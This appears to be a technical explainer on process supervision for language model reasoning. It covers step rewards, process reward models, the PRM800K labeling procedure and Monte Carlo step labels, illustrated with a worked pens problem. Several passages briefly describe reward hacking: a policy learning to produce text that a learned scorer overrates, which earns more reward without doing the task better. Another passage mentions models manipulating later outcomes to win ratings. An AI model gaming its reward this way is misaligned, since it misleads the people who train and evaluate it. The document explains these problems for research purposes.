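# Process supervision of language model reasoning: what rewarding each step adds to training, and what it costs

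## Rewarding final answers and rewarding reasoning steps

Process supervision trains a language model by giving feedback on each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision, the usual alternative, gives feedback only on the final answer. Both apply to models that write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The choice matters most on problems that take many steps, such as those in mathematics and programming, where an early mistake can invalidate the steps after it and faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer.

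*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison of the two methods, using grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) followed with harder competition mathematics. Practice has since leaned towards rewarding final answers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes reinforcement learning for language models as relying increasingly on a single reward at the end.

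### The outcome-supervised loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples to imitate. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing tokens from those probabilities until the solution ends produces one rollout. The term also covers a continuation that completes a half-written solution. A scorer then gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make text with a high reward more likely.

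The reward alone doesn't show how much to adjust the policy. A correct answer is a strong reason to change the policy if it nearly always fails the problem, but no reason if it always solves it. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than a baseline expectation. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* reduces the update to the direction of change that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a score such as the advantage. A positive score makes the token more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

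Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) usually trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward from each point in the text. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't use a second network but samples several solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. The simplest outcome-supervised loop with GRPO runs as follows.

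1. Take a problem with a known answer and sample a group of G solutions from the policy.
2. Run a program that compares each final answer with the known one. Solution i gets a reward r of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

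4. Update the policy, raising the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowering it for the others. A cap limits the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy. Then take new problems and repeat.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. The training run behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16 solutions. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong solution's is about −0.26. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the group provides no signal from the reward.

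The subscript t in the formula stands for the token. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the key idea, a mistake or punctuation. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment, and this loop doesn't do it within a solution. How much that matters depends partly on length. Zhang puts a solution to an easy word problem at around 500 tokens and cites an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 competition. Models that act as agents, calling tools and reading the results over 10 to 100 or more turns, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as that call.

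Giving every step the same credit still works up to a point, because the errors tend to average out. A step that causes failures appears more often in failing solutions than in successful ones, so over many samples it is penalized more than it is rewarded. This averaging takes a lot of time and compute when attempts are long, and it doesn't correct bad steps that don't cause failures.

### Answer checkers and reward models

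The scorer in the loop above is an answer checker, a program with no learned parts. The slides for *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book give two small examples. When the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the checker extracts the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it equals 77. When the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code and returns 1 if the tenth number is 55. According to the same slides, training in practice now mixes several kinds of reward, so a loop that uses only an answer checker is partly a simplification for teaching.

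An outcome reward model (ORM) is a language model trained to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, using solutions that a checker, or sometimes a person, has marked right or wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps and scores each step. A step is whatever unit of reasoning receives its own label, which may be a line, a paragraph, or one action by an agent.

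Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) differ in their training labels. Like a PRM, an ORM commonly produces many scores per solution, one at every token. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training pushes all of an ORM's scores towards the same verdict on the final answer, so the labels carry no information about errors in the reasoning. In Uesato and colleagues' version, both models predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, but the ORM's label records whether the full solution reached the right answer, while the PRM's records whether the steps so far are correct.

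An answer checker needs a reference answer or a set of tests for every problem. A trained reward model needs neither, so it can score solutions to problems without a supplied answer, but it can be wrong in ways that a simple comparison cannot. Another option is an LLM judge, an existing language model prompted to assess a solution or its steps.

Rewarding steps changes how solutions are scored and how advantages are calculated, but leaves sampling and updating the same. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes both ways of scoring. Under outcome supervision, the reward is zero at every token except the last. Under process supervision, a reward model gives a score at each token that ends a step, such as a line break, and the reward is zero at all other tokens. Because a solution now has several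 rewards, the advantage calculation must change too. The process-supervised version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step.

### A worked example

Pens cost 2 dollars for 3. Ana buys 12 pens and pays with a 10-dollar note. How much change does she get? The 12 pens make 4 groups of 3, the groups cost 8 dollars, and the change is 2 dollars. Suppose that the policy writes this instead:

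1. 12 pens make 4 groups.
2. 12 − 4 = 8, so she pays 8 dollars.
3. 10 − 8 = 2.

The answer is right, but the middle step is wrong because it subtracts a number of groups from a number of pens and calls the result dollars. Uesato and colleagues use the term "trace error" for a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct.

The coincidence holds for any number of pens at this price. At 2 dollars for 3, n pens cost 2n/3 dollars, and subtracting the number of groups from the number of pens gives n − n/3, which is also 2n/3. Practice problems that vary only the number of pens would therefore never expose the mistake. If the price were 4 dollars for 3, 12 pens would cost 16 dollars, but the subtraction would still give 8.

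Suppose the solution is one of a group of four attempts. One of the others is correct throughout. Another gets the correct cost of 8 dollars but then writes 10 − 8 = 3. The last miscounts the groups as 3, which gives a cost of 6 dollars and change of 4 dollars. The table shows what each method assigns, assuming a perfect PRM that returns 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The final column uses the summing rule from *DeepSeekMath*.

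| Attempt | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token | Step rewards | Advantage in steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts groups from pens | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −1 |
| Sound throughout | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | +3, +2, +1 |
| Slips in the last line | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1, 1, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Miscounts the groups | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −3, −2, −1 |

Outcome supervision reinforces the bogus subtraction as strongly as the sound solution. It also penalizes two good steps in the attempt that goes wrong only at the end. More samples would eventually offset this penalty, because those two steps appear in many successful solutions. More samples would not correct the subtraction, because it never leads to a wrong bill at this price.

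With step rewards, the subtraction gets −2, the heaviest penalty in its solution. The closing line, 10 − 8 = 2, is correct arithmetic but gets 0, because a step is labeled correct only if everything so far is correct. The opening line is correct but gets −1, because the summing rule also counts what happens later. Step rewards therefore target the error more precisely than before, but they don't penalize only the wrong step. The same opening line gets +3 in the correct attempt and +1 in the attempt with an error at the end, so its total across the group is still positive.

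A model trained only on final answers can reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues asked one such model how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

### Choosing among solutions and training the policy

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of a PRM into two kinds. A PRM can help select an answer at inference time, or it can supply rewards during the policy's training.

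The simplest way to pick a solution is best-of-N. The policy writes N complete solutions, a reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct to get a single score for the solution. If a PRM gave the three steps of the faulty pens solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.06. A sound solution with steps at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 would score about 0.94, and the system would return it. Both solutions end at 2 dollars, so a test that grades only final answers would show no gain, but a pupil reading the working would benefit. A PRM can also guide a search by comparing candidate next steps before the solution is complete.

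Using a PRM in training is much harder than using it in best-of-N, because training changes the policy and best-of-N does not. Suppose the PRM overrates steps that restate the question in confident language. In best-of-N, this flaw can do damage only when one of the N solutions happens to contain such steps. In training, the policy is rewarded for writing them, so it writes more of them and soon produces text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. The policy then earns more reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

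Evidence for one use therefore does not carry over to the other without further testing. Lightman and colleagues assessed their reward models only by best-of-N and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their results are evidence of how well a PRM ranks a fixed model's solutions, not of what happens when training a policy against the PRM's scores.

### Why people want step rewards and why many avoid them

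The most obvious advantage of rewarding steps is that the labels show exactly where a solution goes wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions a model writes to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling another one "wrong" teaches a reward model little. A label that marks the first wrong step teaches it more. Step labels also reward reasoning that a person has approved, or that a model of human approval rates highly, whereas an outcome reward accepts any reasoning that reaches the right answer. This difference matters in teaching, where the reasoning is most of what students need to learn.

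Uesato and colleagues also make an AI safety argument for rewarding each step, but did not test it. If people judge each action on its merits, a model gains nothing by manipulating what happens afterwards to earn better ratings. This argument depends on each reward applying only to its own action, so a rule that adds later rewards to earlier steps, like the one in the table, weakens it.

Step rewards also have drawbacks. Human step labels require skilled annotators, and Xi and colleagues note that the resulting scores may reflect the annotators' preferences as well as correctness. A PRM is one more large model to train, run and keep up to date, and the model being trained can exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking, the computation needed for retraining and the added complexity as reasons for using rule-based checks on reasoning tasks. These reasons favour programs over learned scorers,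 so they apply to ORMs as much as to PRMs. Step rewards are more affected, however, because programs that can check an intermediate step in ordinary prose are hard to find.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The pens problem is hard to classify under this rule. A program can check the answer of 2 dollars with perfect reliability, but whether the answer is a complete measure of success depends on whether anyone needs the reasoning to be correct, or needs the model to solve the problem when the price changes.

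## Defining a step and having people label it

Before anyone can label or reward a step, someone has to decide where each step ends. Only the last token of a step carries a reward, so the choice determines where rewards can fall. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write τ_k for the last token of step k and R_k for its reward. A solution y to problem x, written in K steps, then earns a total of

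$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})$$

where $y_{\le \tau_k}$ is the text up to the end of step k. If the whole solution is one step, this is outcome supervision. If every token is a step, it is a reward on each token. Process supervision covers the range in between, and the formula gives no guidance on how long a step should be.

### Where one step ends

Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, as did Lightman and colleagues. That suits school problems, where a line usually holds one calculation, but line breaks also reflect layout. One of Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked a solution as faulty because it had a blank step before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct. According to Zheng and colleagues, PRMs also sometimes penalize a valid partial step because the solution was split at an awkward place.

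Splitting a solution in the wrong place can also hide an error. In the pens solution, the faulty line reads "12 − 4 = 8, so she pays 8 dollars". If the line is split at the comma, both halves are true, because 12 − 4 is 8 and the pens do cost 8 dollars. The mistake is in inferring the second from the first, so an annotator who checked each half only for truth would pass both. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) addresses this by counting a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before.

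Models that reason at length write thousands of loosely structured tokens, and splitting these at blank lines produces too many pieces for a person to label. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask such as analysing the problem or checking a result. They further divided any section of more than 50 pieces. Their 1,236 solutions average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections.

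Other methods do not ask a model to do the grouping. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts the text at tokens from a predefined list. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning into spans of roughly equal length, regardless of content. A fixed span can start in the middle of a calculation, which matters little if a program computes the score but would make a human annotator's job very awkward. *PDCR* (2026) describes placing boundaries according to the model's confidence in its next token, in the hope of finding real decision points. *TRACES* (2026) objects that such cuts often fall between equations and require access to the model's internals. It also reports that the literature has no agreed definition of a reasoning step.

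Steps have a more natural boundary in agents, since each action adds to what the agent has found out or done. But a single action can still have several parts. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) studied agents that write a thought, choose a tool and supply the tool's input. Annotators marked all three separately, so an agent that picks the right weather service but enters the wrong day gets credit for its choice of tool but not for the input.

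Sometimes the model that writes the solutions needs retraining before its output splits cleanly into steps. Lightman and colleagues showed their base model a few examples of the format and had it solve problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and trained the base model on them for one pass. They did this to teach the model to put each step on its own line, not to make it better at mathematics.

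Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, did something similar for long reasoning. They replaced every line break in about 2,000 solutions with a space, had language models divide the text again into coherent steps, and trained a generator on the result. They also tested how much the splitting rule mattered on solutions from a different model. Four PRMs each chose among ten solutions per problem, split either at blank lines or at words that signal reconsideration. On a 30-problem competition, changing the rule moved no PRM's score by more than one problem. The test was small and covered only one use, but it suggests that rough boundaries may be good enough for selecting answers.

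### Three meanings of a good step

Once the step boundaries are fixed, a "good" step can still mean at least three things. The step can be correct so far, meaning that neither it nor any earlier step contains an error. It can have a high chance of success, meaning that the policy will probably reach the right answer from there. Or it can make progress, meaning that it raises that chance.

V_t is the chance that the policy reaches the right answer when it continues from the end of step t. The chance-of-success label is V_t, and the progress label is V_t − V_{t−1}. We assume that the policy solves the pens problem half the time from scratch, so V_0 is 0.50. The other values in the table are also invented, but their order is plausible.

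| Step | Correct so far | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens make 4 groups. | 1 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 12 − 4 = 8, so she pays 8 dollars. | 0 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 10 − 8 = 2. | 0 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The bogus subtraction fails the correctness test but makes the most progress of any line, because it produces the right bill and leaves only an easy subtraction. Chance of success and progress both depend on final answers, so, like outcome supervision, they can reward a wrong step that leads to the right answer. The progress labels add up to 0.50, the total rise from V_0 to the final answer, so in effect they divide the outcome among the steps.

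The meanings can also lead to different labels for a harmless step. The line "12 is also 2 × 6" would be correct, but it probably wouldn't change the policy's chance of success, so it would make no progress. *Stepwise Penalization* uses a version of progress to shorten reasoning. It gives a step a positive reward only if the step raises the model's confidence in the answer above the highest level so far, so later repetition gets no reward.

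People use "process reward model" (PRM) for models trained on different kinds of labels, which makes results hard to compare. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some PRMs estimate the chance of eventual success while others judge whether each step is correct. Uesato and colleagues' ORM and PRM differ in the same way. A program can estimate the chance of success by sampling continuations and counting the right answers, but labeling correctness takes judgment, so the early studies paid people to do it.

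### Stopping at the first error

Once a solution contains an error, it is unclear what would make a later step correct, even if the step's arithmetic is right, as in "10 − 8 = 2". In both early studies, annotators marked only the first error, which avoided the question. Uesato and colleagues then labeled every later step incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabeled.

Either way, the label is a single number, the position of the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses j for this number and sets j = T + 1 if a solution of T steps has no errors. A ten-step solution therefore has eleven possible labels, compared with two under outcome supervision.

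Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. They wanted a straightforward comparison with outcome supervision. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision a larger information advantage. Stopping also limits the work, because when nobody can simply check the final answer, a person judging the solution has to read as far as the first mistake anyway.

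The convention works well for short solutions, which rarely recover from an error. It works less well for newer models, which often go back and correct their mistakes. Suppose the policy follows its subtraction with "Wait, pens minus groups isn't a price. 4 groups at 2 dollars cost 8 dollars", and then finishes correctly. Its first error is in the same place as before, so the correction gets no credit.

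Yang and colleagues tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two PRMs, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Part of this drop follows from the convention, since a PRM that has learned to treat errors as permanent should reject a solution that contains one. Rejecting such solutions is a fault if the user wants a reliable answer rather than error-free reasoning.

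Their alternative labels a step wrong if it builds on a mistake (error propagation) and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach (error cessation). The steps of the repaired pens solution would get 1, 0 and then 1 for each remaining step.

To measure the benefit of labeling steps after the first error, they trained one PRM on labels for all steps and another on the same solutions with labels only up to the first error. When each PRM chose the best of 64 solutions, the one trained on all steps scored 79.2% against 78.0% on 500 MATH problems, and 23.3% against 20.0% on the 30-problem competition, a difference of one problem. When they gave the other PRM extra solutions, so that both had the same number of labels, the gap on MATH disappeared. The gap on the competition widened to two problems, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Labeling every step therefore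 seems to help mainly because each solution yields more labels.

Two papers from 2026 extend these rules. *AgentProcessBench* labels an agent's steps +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for exploration that neither helps much nor does harm. After a mistake, steps that depend on it are also labeled −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* uses the same scale and gives 0 to a reasonable tool call that fails because a page is missing or a server is slow.

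A correction can be unnecessary. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sorts the steps of correct solutions into five categories, including "reversion", which covers needless second-guessing of reasoning that was already right. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), an LLM judge marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it, even when the final answer is right. These schemes are compatible with Yang and colleagues' rules. A wrong step still counts as wrong after it is corrected, and the correction earns credit only if there was an error to correct.

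Annotators working for He and colleagues labeled long reasoning too, recording whether each section was useful, whether it contained an error, whether it tried a new strategy and whether it reflected on earlier work. When they found an error, they also identified the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it. They judged 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless. The researchers had used automatic checks to steer annotators towards solutions that probably contained errors, so these shares may not hold for long reasoning in general.

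### The "major mistake" procedure

In Uesato and colleagues' study, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or that must be undone to reach the correct solution.

An annotator who applied this definition literally could accept the pens subtraction, because the line states the correct bill and the right answer can still be reached. The annotator would catch the mistake only by treating the unjustified "so" as incorrect information. The definition combines whether the reasoning is correct so far with something close to the chance of reaching the right answer, and the two usually agree on simple arithmetic.

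The researchers screened annotators using solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to identify that mistake correctly in at least three out of four solutions, and 21 of 91 did. Because the budget was small, the researchers chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and had people label three solutions to each. For 20% of the problems, two people labeled each solution. The researchers removed all work by anyone who agreed with the other annotator less than 75% of the time, and dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution.

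On the remaining duplicates, annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same duplicates to decide whom to remove. Agreement was weaker when annotators measured trace errors, for which they judged only solutions with correct final answers. They gave the same verdict on 87% of these, but most of the solutions were sound, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually has a fairly obvious cause, while a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer is subtler. Human labels are therefore least reliable on trace errors, which an answer checker cannot detect.

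### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on solutions to the harder MATH problems, and released them as PRM800K. Their annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. They labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also moves towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

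In the pens solution, counting the groups would be positive and the subtraction would be negative. A line that only repeated that Ana has a 10-dollar note would be neutral. The scale records progress as well as correctness, although progress here is a person's impression, not a measured change in the chance of success. The neutral label also let the researchers postpone decisions about ambiguous steps, such as technically valid but poor suggestions. They later counted neutral steps as positive, which changed their results by less than one percentage point.

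Labeling took place in two phases. In phase 1, the model generated several alternatives at each step. If the annotator rated them all negative, they could write a better one, and the solution then continued from a good step. This was slow because many alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps or needed constant correction. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

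In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the annotator stopped at the first negative step. The researchers divided this phase into ten rounds, called generations. In each generation, they sampled solutions, ranked them with the current PRM, sent selected ones to the annotators, and retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

Before phase 2, every annotator had to label 30 screening questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each generation of data collection then included 10 to 20 hidden test problems. The researchers removed annotators whose work quality fell too far and used the common mistakes to write training material. In total, they collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After discarding the quality-control labels and steps that annotators could not complete, they trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000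 problems.

Correcting a step and then continuing proved cumbersome in phase 1, but it may suit agents better. Nath and colleagues had people rewrite each incorrect part of a tool call before the agent went on, and collected 1,731 step labels this way. Every step then follows a correct history, so labelers never have to decide how to judge steps that come after an error. However, a person must stay with the agent until it finishes, and the later steps respond to a history that a person partly wrote.

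### Choosing which solutions people label

Having people label solutions that contain obvious errors wastes effort, because the PRM can already spot those errors. Phase 2 therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. Lightman and colleagues selected convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in the wrong answer. Unless the answer checker misgraded the solution, the PRM must be mistaken about at least one of its steps. About 85% of phase 1 solutions reached the right answer, compared with 13% in phase 2. Even so, 74% of the phase 2 labels were for correct steps, since a convincing wrong solution usually begins with correct steps.

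Human labels were too expensive for the researchers to collect a second dataset without active learning, so they estimated the benefit of active learning in a simulation. They used their large PRM instead of human annotators to label training data for smaller PRMs. A small selecting model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labeling, 80% were the wrong solutions it scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The researchers compared how fast performance rose with and without this selection, and estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times more data-efficient. Performance with the largest selected dataset fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because that dataset included 200 of the 1,000 solutions available for each problem, which limited how selective it could be.

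"Let's Verify Step by Step" also reports retraining the selecting model repeatedly as new labels arrived. The process became unstable for reasons the researchers could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better than before. Phase 2 of PRM800K also retrained its selecting PRM between generations. The simulation supports choosing convincing wrong answers to label, but there is no evidence that the repeated retraining helped.

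### The labor compared with an answer checker

An answer checker needs only a short reference answer. For the grade-school dataset, Uesato and colleagues put its length at 1 to 4 tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a full worked solution. The same answer works for checking every attempt at the problem, whereas a step label applies only to the solution the annotator read.

The difference grows quickly in reinforcement learning. The training run behind *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 attempts at the same problem. At that size, the 75,000 labeled solutions in PRM800K would cover about 4,700 groups. People can therefore label enough steps to train a PRM that scores new solutions, but not enough to score every rollout directly. If only the final answer matters, the extra labor may bring little benefit. On grade-school math problems, Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer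 error rates whether feedback was given on each step or only on the final answer.

Step labels also don't remove the need for known answers. Uesato and colleagues used these answers to find problems the model got wrong, and Lightman and colleagues used them to find convincing wrong solutions. Both studies used step labels in addition to outcome labels.

Harder reasoning takes more time and money to label. He and colleagues paid about 15 dollars to have each long solution labeled. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each one, and five more people made spot checks across the dataset. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians label every step of leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, counting any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. Labeling and three rounds of review took more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or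 about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

But more than three quarters of those solutions were to open-ended problems such as proofs, which have no short answer for a program to compare. An expert has to read such a solution until they find an error or reach the end just to mark it right or wrong, so most of the difference in labor between the two methods disappears.

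## Producing step labels automatically

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. The most common method is Monte Carlo labeling. A program cuts a solution off after some step, a model finishes it several times, and an answer checker counts how many of the finished versions reach the right answer. These labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct, and a lot of later work tries to fix the problems this causes.

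### Completing each prefix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, used this method to build a large training set without human step labels. A model called the completer writes N continuations from the end of step i, which end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The hard label is 1 if any of them matches the reference answer $a^*$, and the soft label is the share that match:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

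If 3 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

The researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter completer finish every prefix 8 times. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 solutions to MATH. They trained their PRM on the hard labels mainly for convenience, since it could then learn to predict one of two special tokens, "has potential" or "no potential", through ordinary language-model training.

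Wang and colleagues checked the labels by marking 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time. Larger values of N made the hard labels less accurate, which Wang and colleagues attributed to false positives (wrong steps labeled as good).

A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation from it succeeds, so sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to get a 1. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance of that error is 19% with 4 continuations, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64. Sampling too few continuations causes the opposite error. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all 8 continuations fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a 0.

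Soft labels don't have this problem, and in the same check they moved closer to the human labels as N grew. But they are imprecise when there are few continuations. With 8 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues against training a PRM to reproduce such a ratio as if it were the true chance of success, because a second round of sampling could give a different ratio. It instead treats the label as a count, such as 3 successes in 8 trials, which also records how much evidence there is.

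Label quality also depends on the completer. In Wang and colleagues' check, larger completers gave better labels, and a completer whose training data excluded the test questions gave much worse ones. Labels are therefore probably less accurate on problems unlike those the completer was trained on.

### The cost in generated tokens

Once the policy has written a solution, an outcome label requires only a comparison of two answers. Monte Carlo labels require a lot more text. Suppose a solution has L tokens in K equal steps. After step i, a fraction (K − i)/K of the solution remains, and the completer writes that much N times. If the continuations are as long as the text they replace, the total is

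$$\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} N \cdot \frac{K-i}{K} \cdot L = \frac{N(K-1)}{2}\, L$$

The sum stops at K − 1 because the last step already contains the answer. With N = 8, labeling a 10-step solution takes 36 times as many tokens as writing it, and labeling a 100-step solution takes 396 times as many. If steps keep the same length, doubling the number of steps also doubles L, so labeling takes roughly four times as many tokens.

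This means the method requires a lot of computation for models that reason at length. The long solutions that He and colleagues collected average 4,418 tokens in 16 sections. Completing every prefix of such a solution 8 times would take about 265,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the computing cost but consider it much lower than the cost of human annotation.

### Searching for the first error

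If only the first error matters, testing every prefix is unnecessary. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds that error by repeatedly halving the solution.

1. Take a rollout and cut it in the middle.
2. Sample k = 8 completions from the cut. If any of them reaches the right answer, treat the first half as correct and look for the error in the second half. If none does, look in the first half.
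3. Halve the remaining part in the same way until it is short enough to count as a single step.
4. Store every tested prefix and its completions in a tree, choose one of the stored completions, and search that one.

For a solution with M steps, this takes on the order of k log M rollouts instead of kM. The researchers aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces. With eight rollouts per cut, testing all 15 cuts between pieces would take 120 rollouts, while four halvings take 32. If the error is equally likely to be in any piece, the average number of tokens generated falls from 60 times the length of the solution to 16 times.

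Binary search finds the first error only if the completer can succeed from every prefix before that error and from none after it. One misleading test sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests cannot correct the mistake.

The tree makes further use of the completions. Each completion from a stored prefix is itself a solution that the algorithm can search, so one prefix can lead to several different errors. OmegaPRM gives priority to wrong answers that start from prefixes with a high success rate, following Lightman and colleagues' choice of convincing wrong solutions. The priority score for a completion r from a prefix s is

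$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

Here MC(s) is the share of completions from prefix s that succeed, len(r) is the completion's length in tokens, α is 0.5, β is 0.9 and L is 500. A 500-token completion scores 0.83 if 7 of the 8 completions from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only 1 did. The algorithm adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the brute-force method produced 200,000. Halving solutions split into 16 pieces would not alone explain a 75-fold difference, so most of it presumably comes from reusing completions. Many of the labels share opening steps, so they are not fully independent. Luo and colleagues trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels. They note that the method still needs a reference answer for every problem, which rules out open-ended tasks.

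### How a wrong step gets a good label

The bogus pens subtraction produces the right bill, and we assumed earlier that the policy succeeds from there 95% of the time. A completer of the same ability would give that step a soft label close to 0.95 and almost certainly a hard label of 1. More samples would only make those labels more certain.

Binary search has the same weakness. If the policy had followed the subtraction with "10 − 8 = 3", completions from the second line would still succeed, so the search would place the first error in the third line and treat the subtraction as correct.

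A wrong step can also get a good label because the completer corrects it. In another of our attempts, the policy counts 3 groups of pens instead of 4. A strong completer may recount and finish with the right change, which gives the miscount a hard label of 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* shows that a PRM trained on such labels can score steps wrongly. Its baseline PRM, trained on Monte Carlo labels, gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number.

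*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied where these errors occur. It used four completers to locate the first error in 3,400 solutions that people had already labeled, and measured how often each completer could solve each problem from scratch. On problems that a completer usually failed, its labels tended to place the error too early, because it couldn't reach the right answer even from correct steps. The strongest completer placed errors too late mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could repair mistakes. A stronger completer therefore places fewer errors too early but can place more of them too late.

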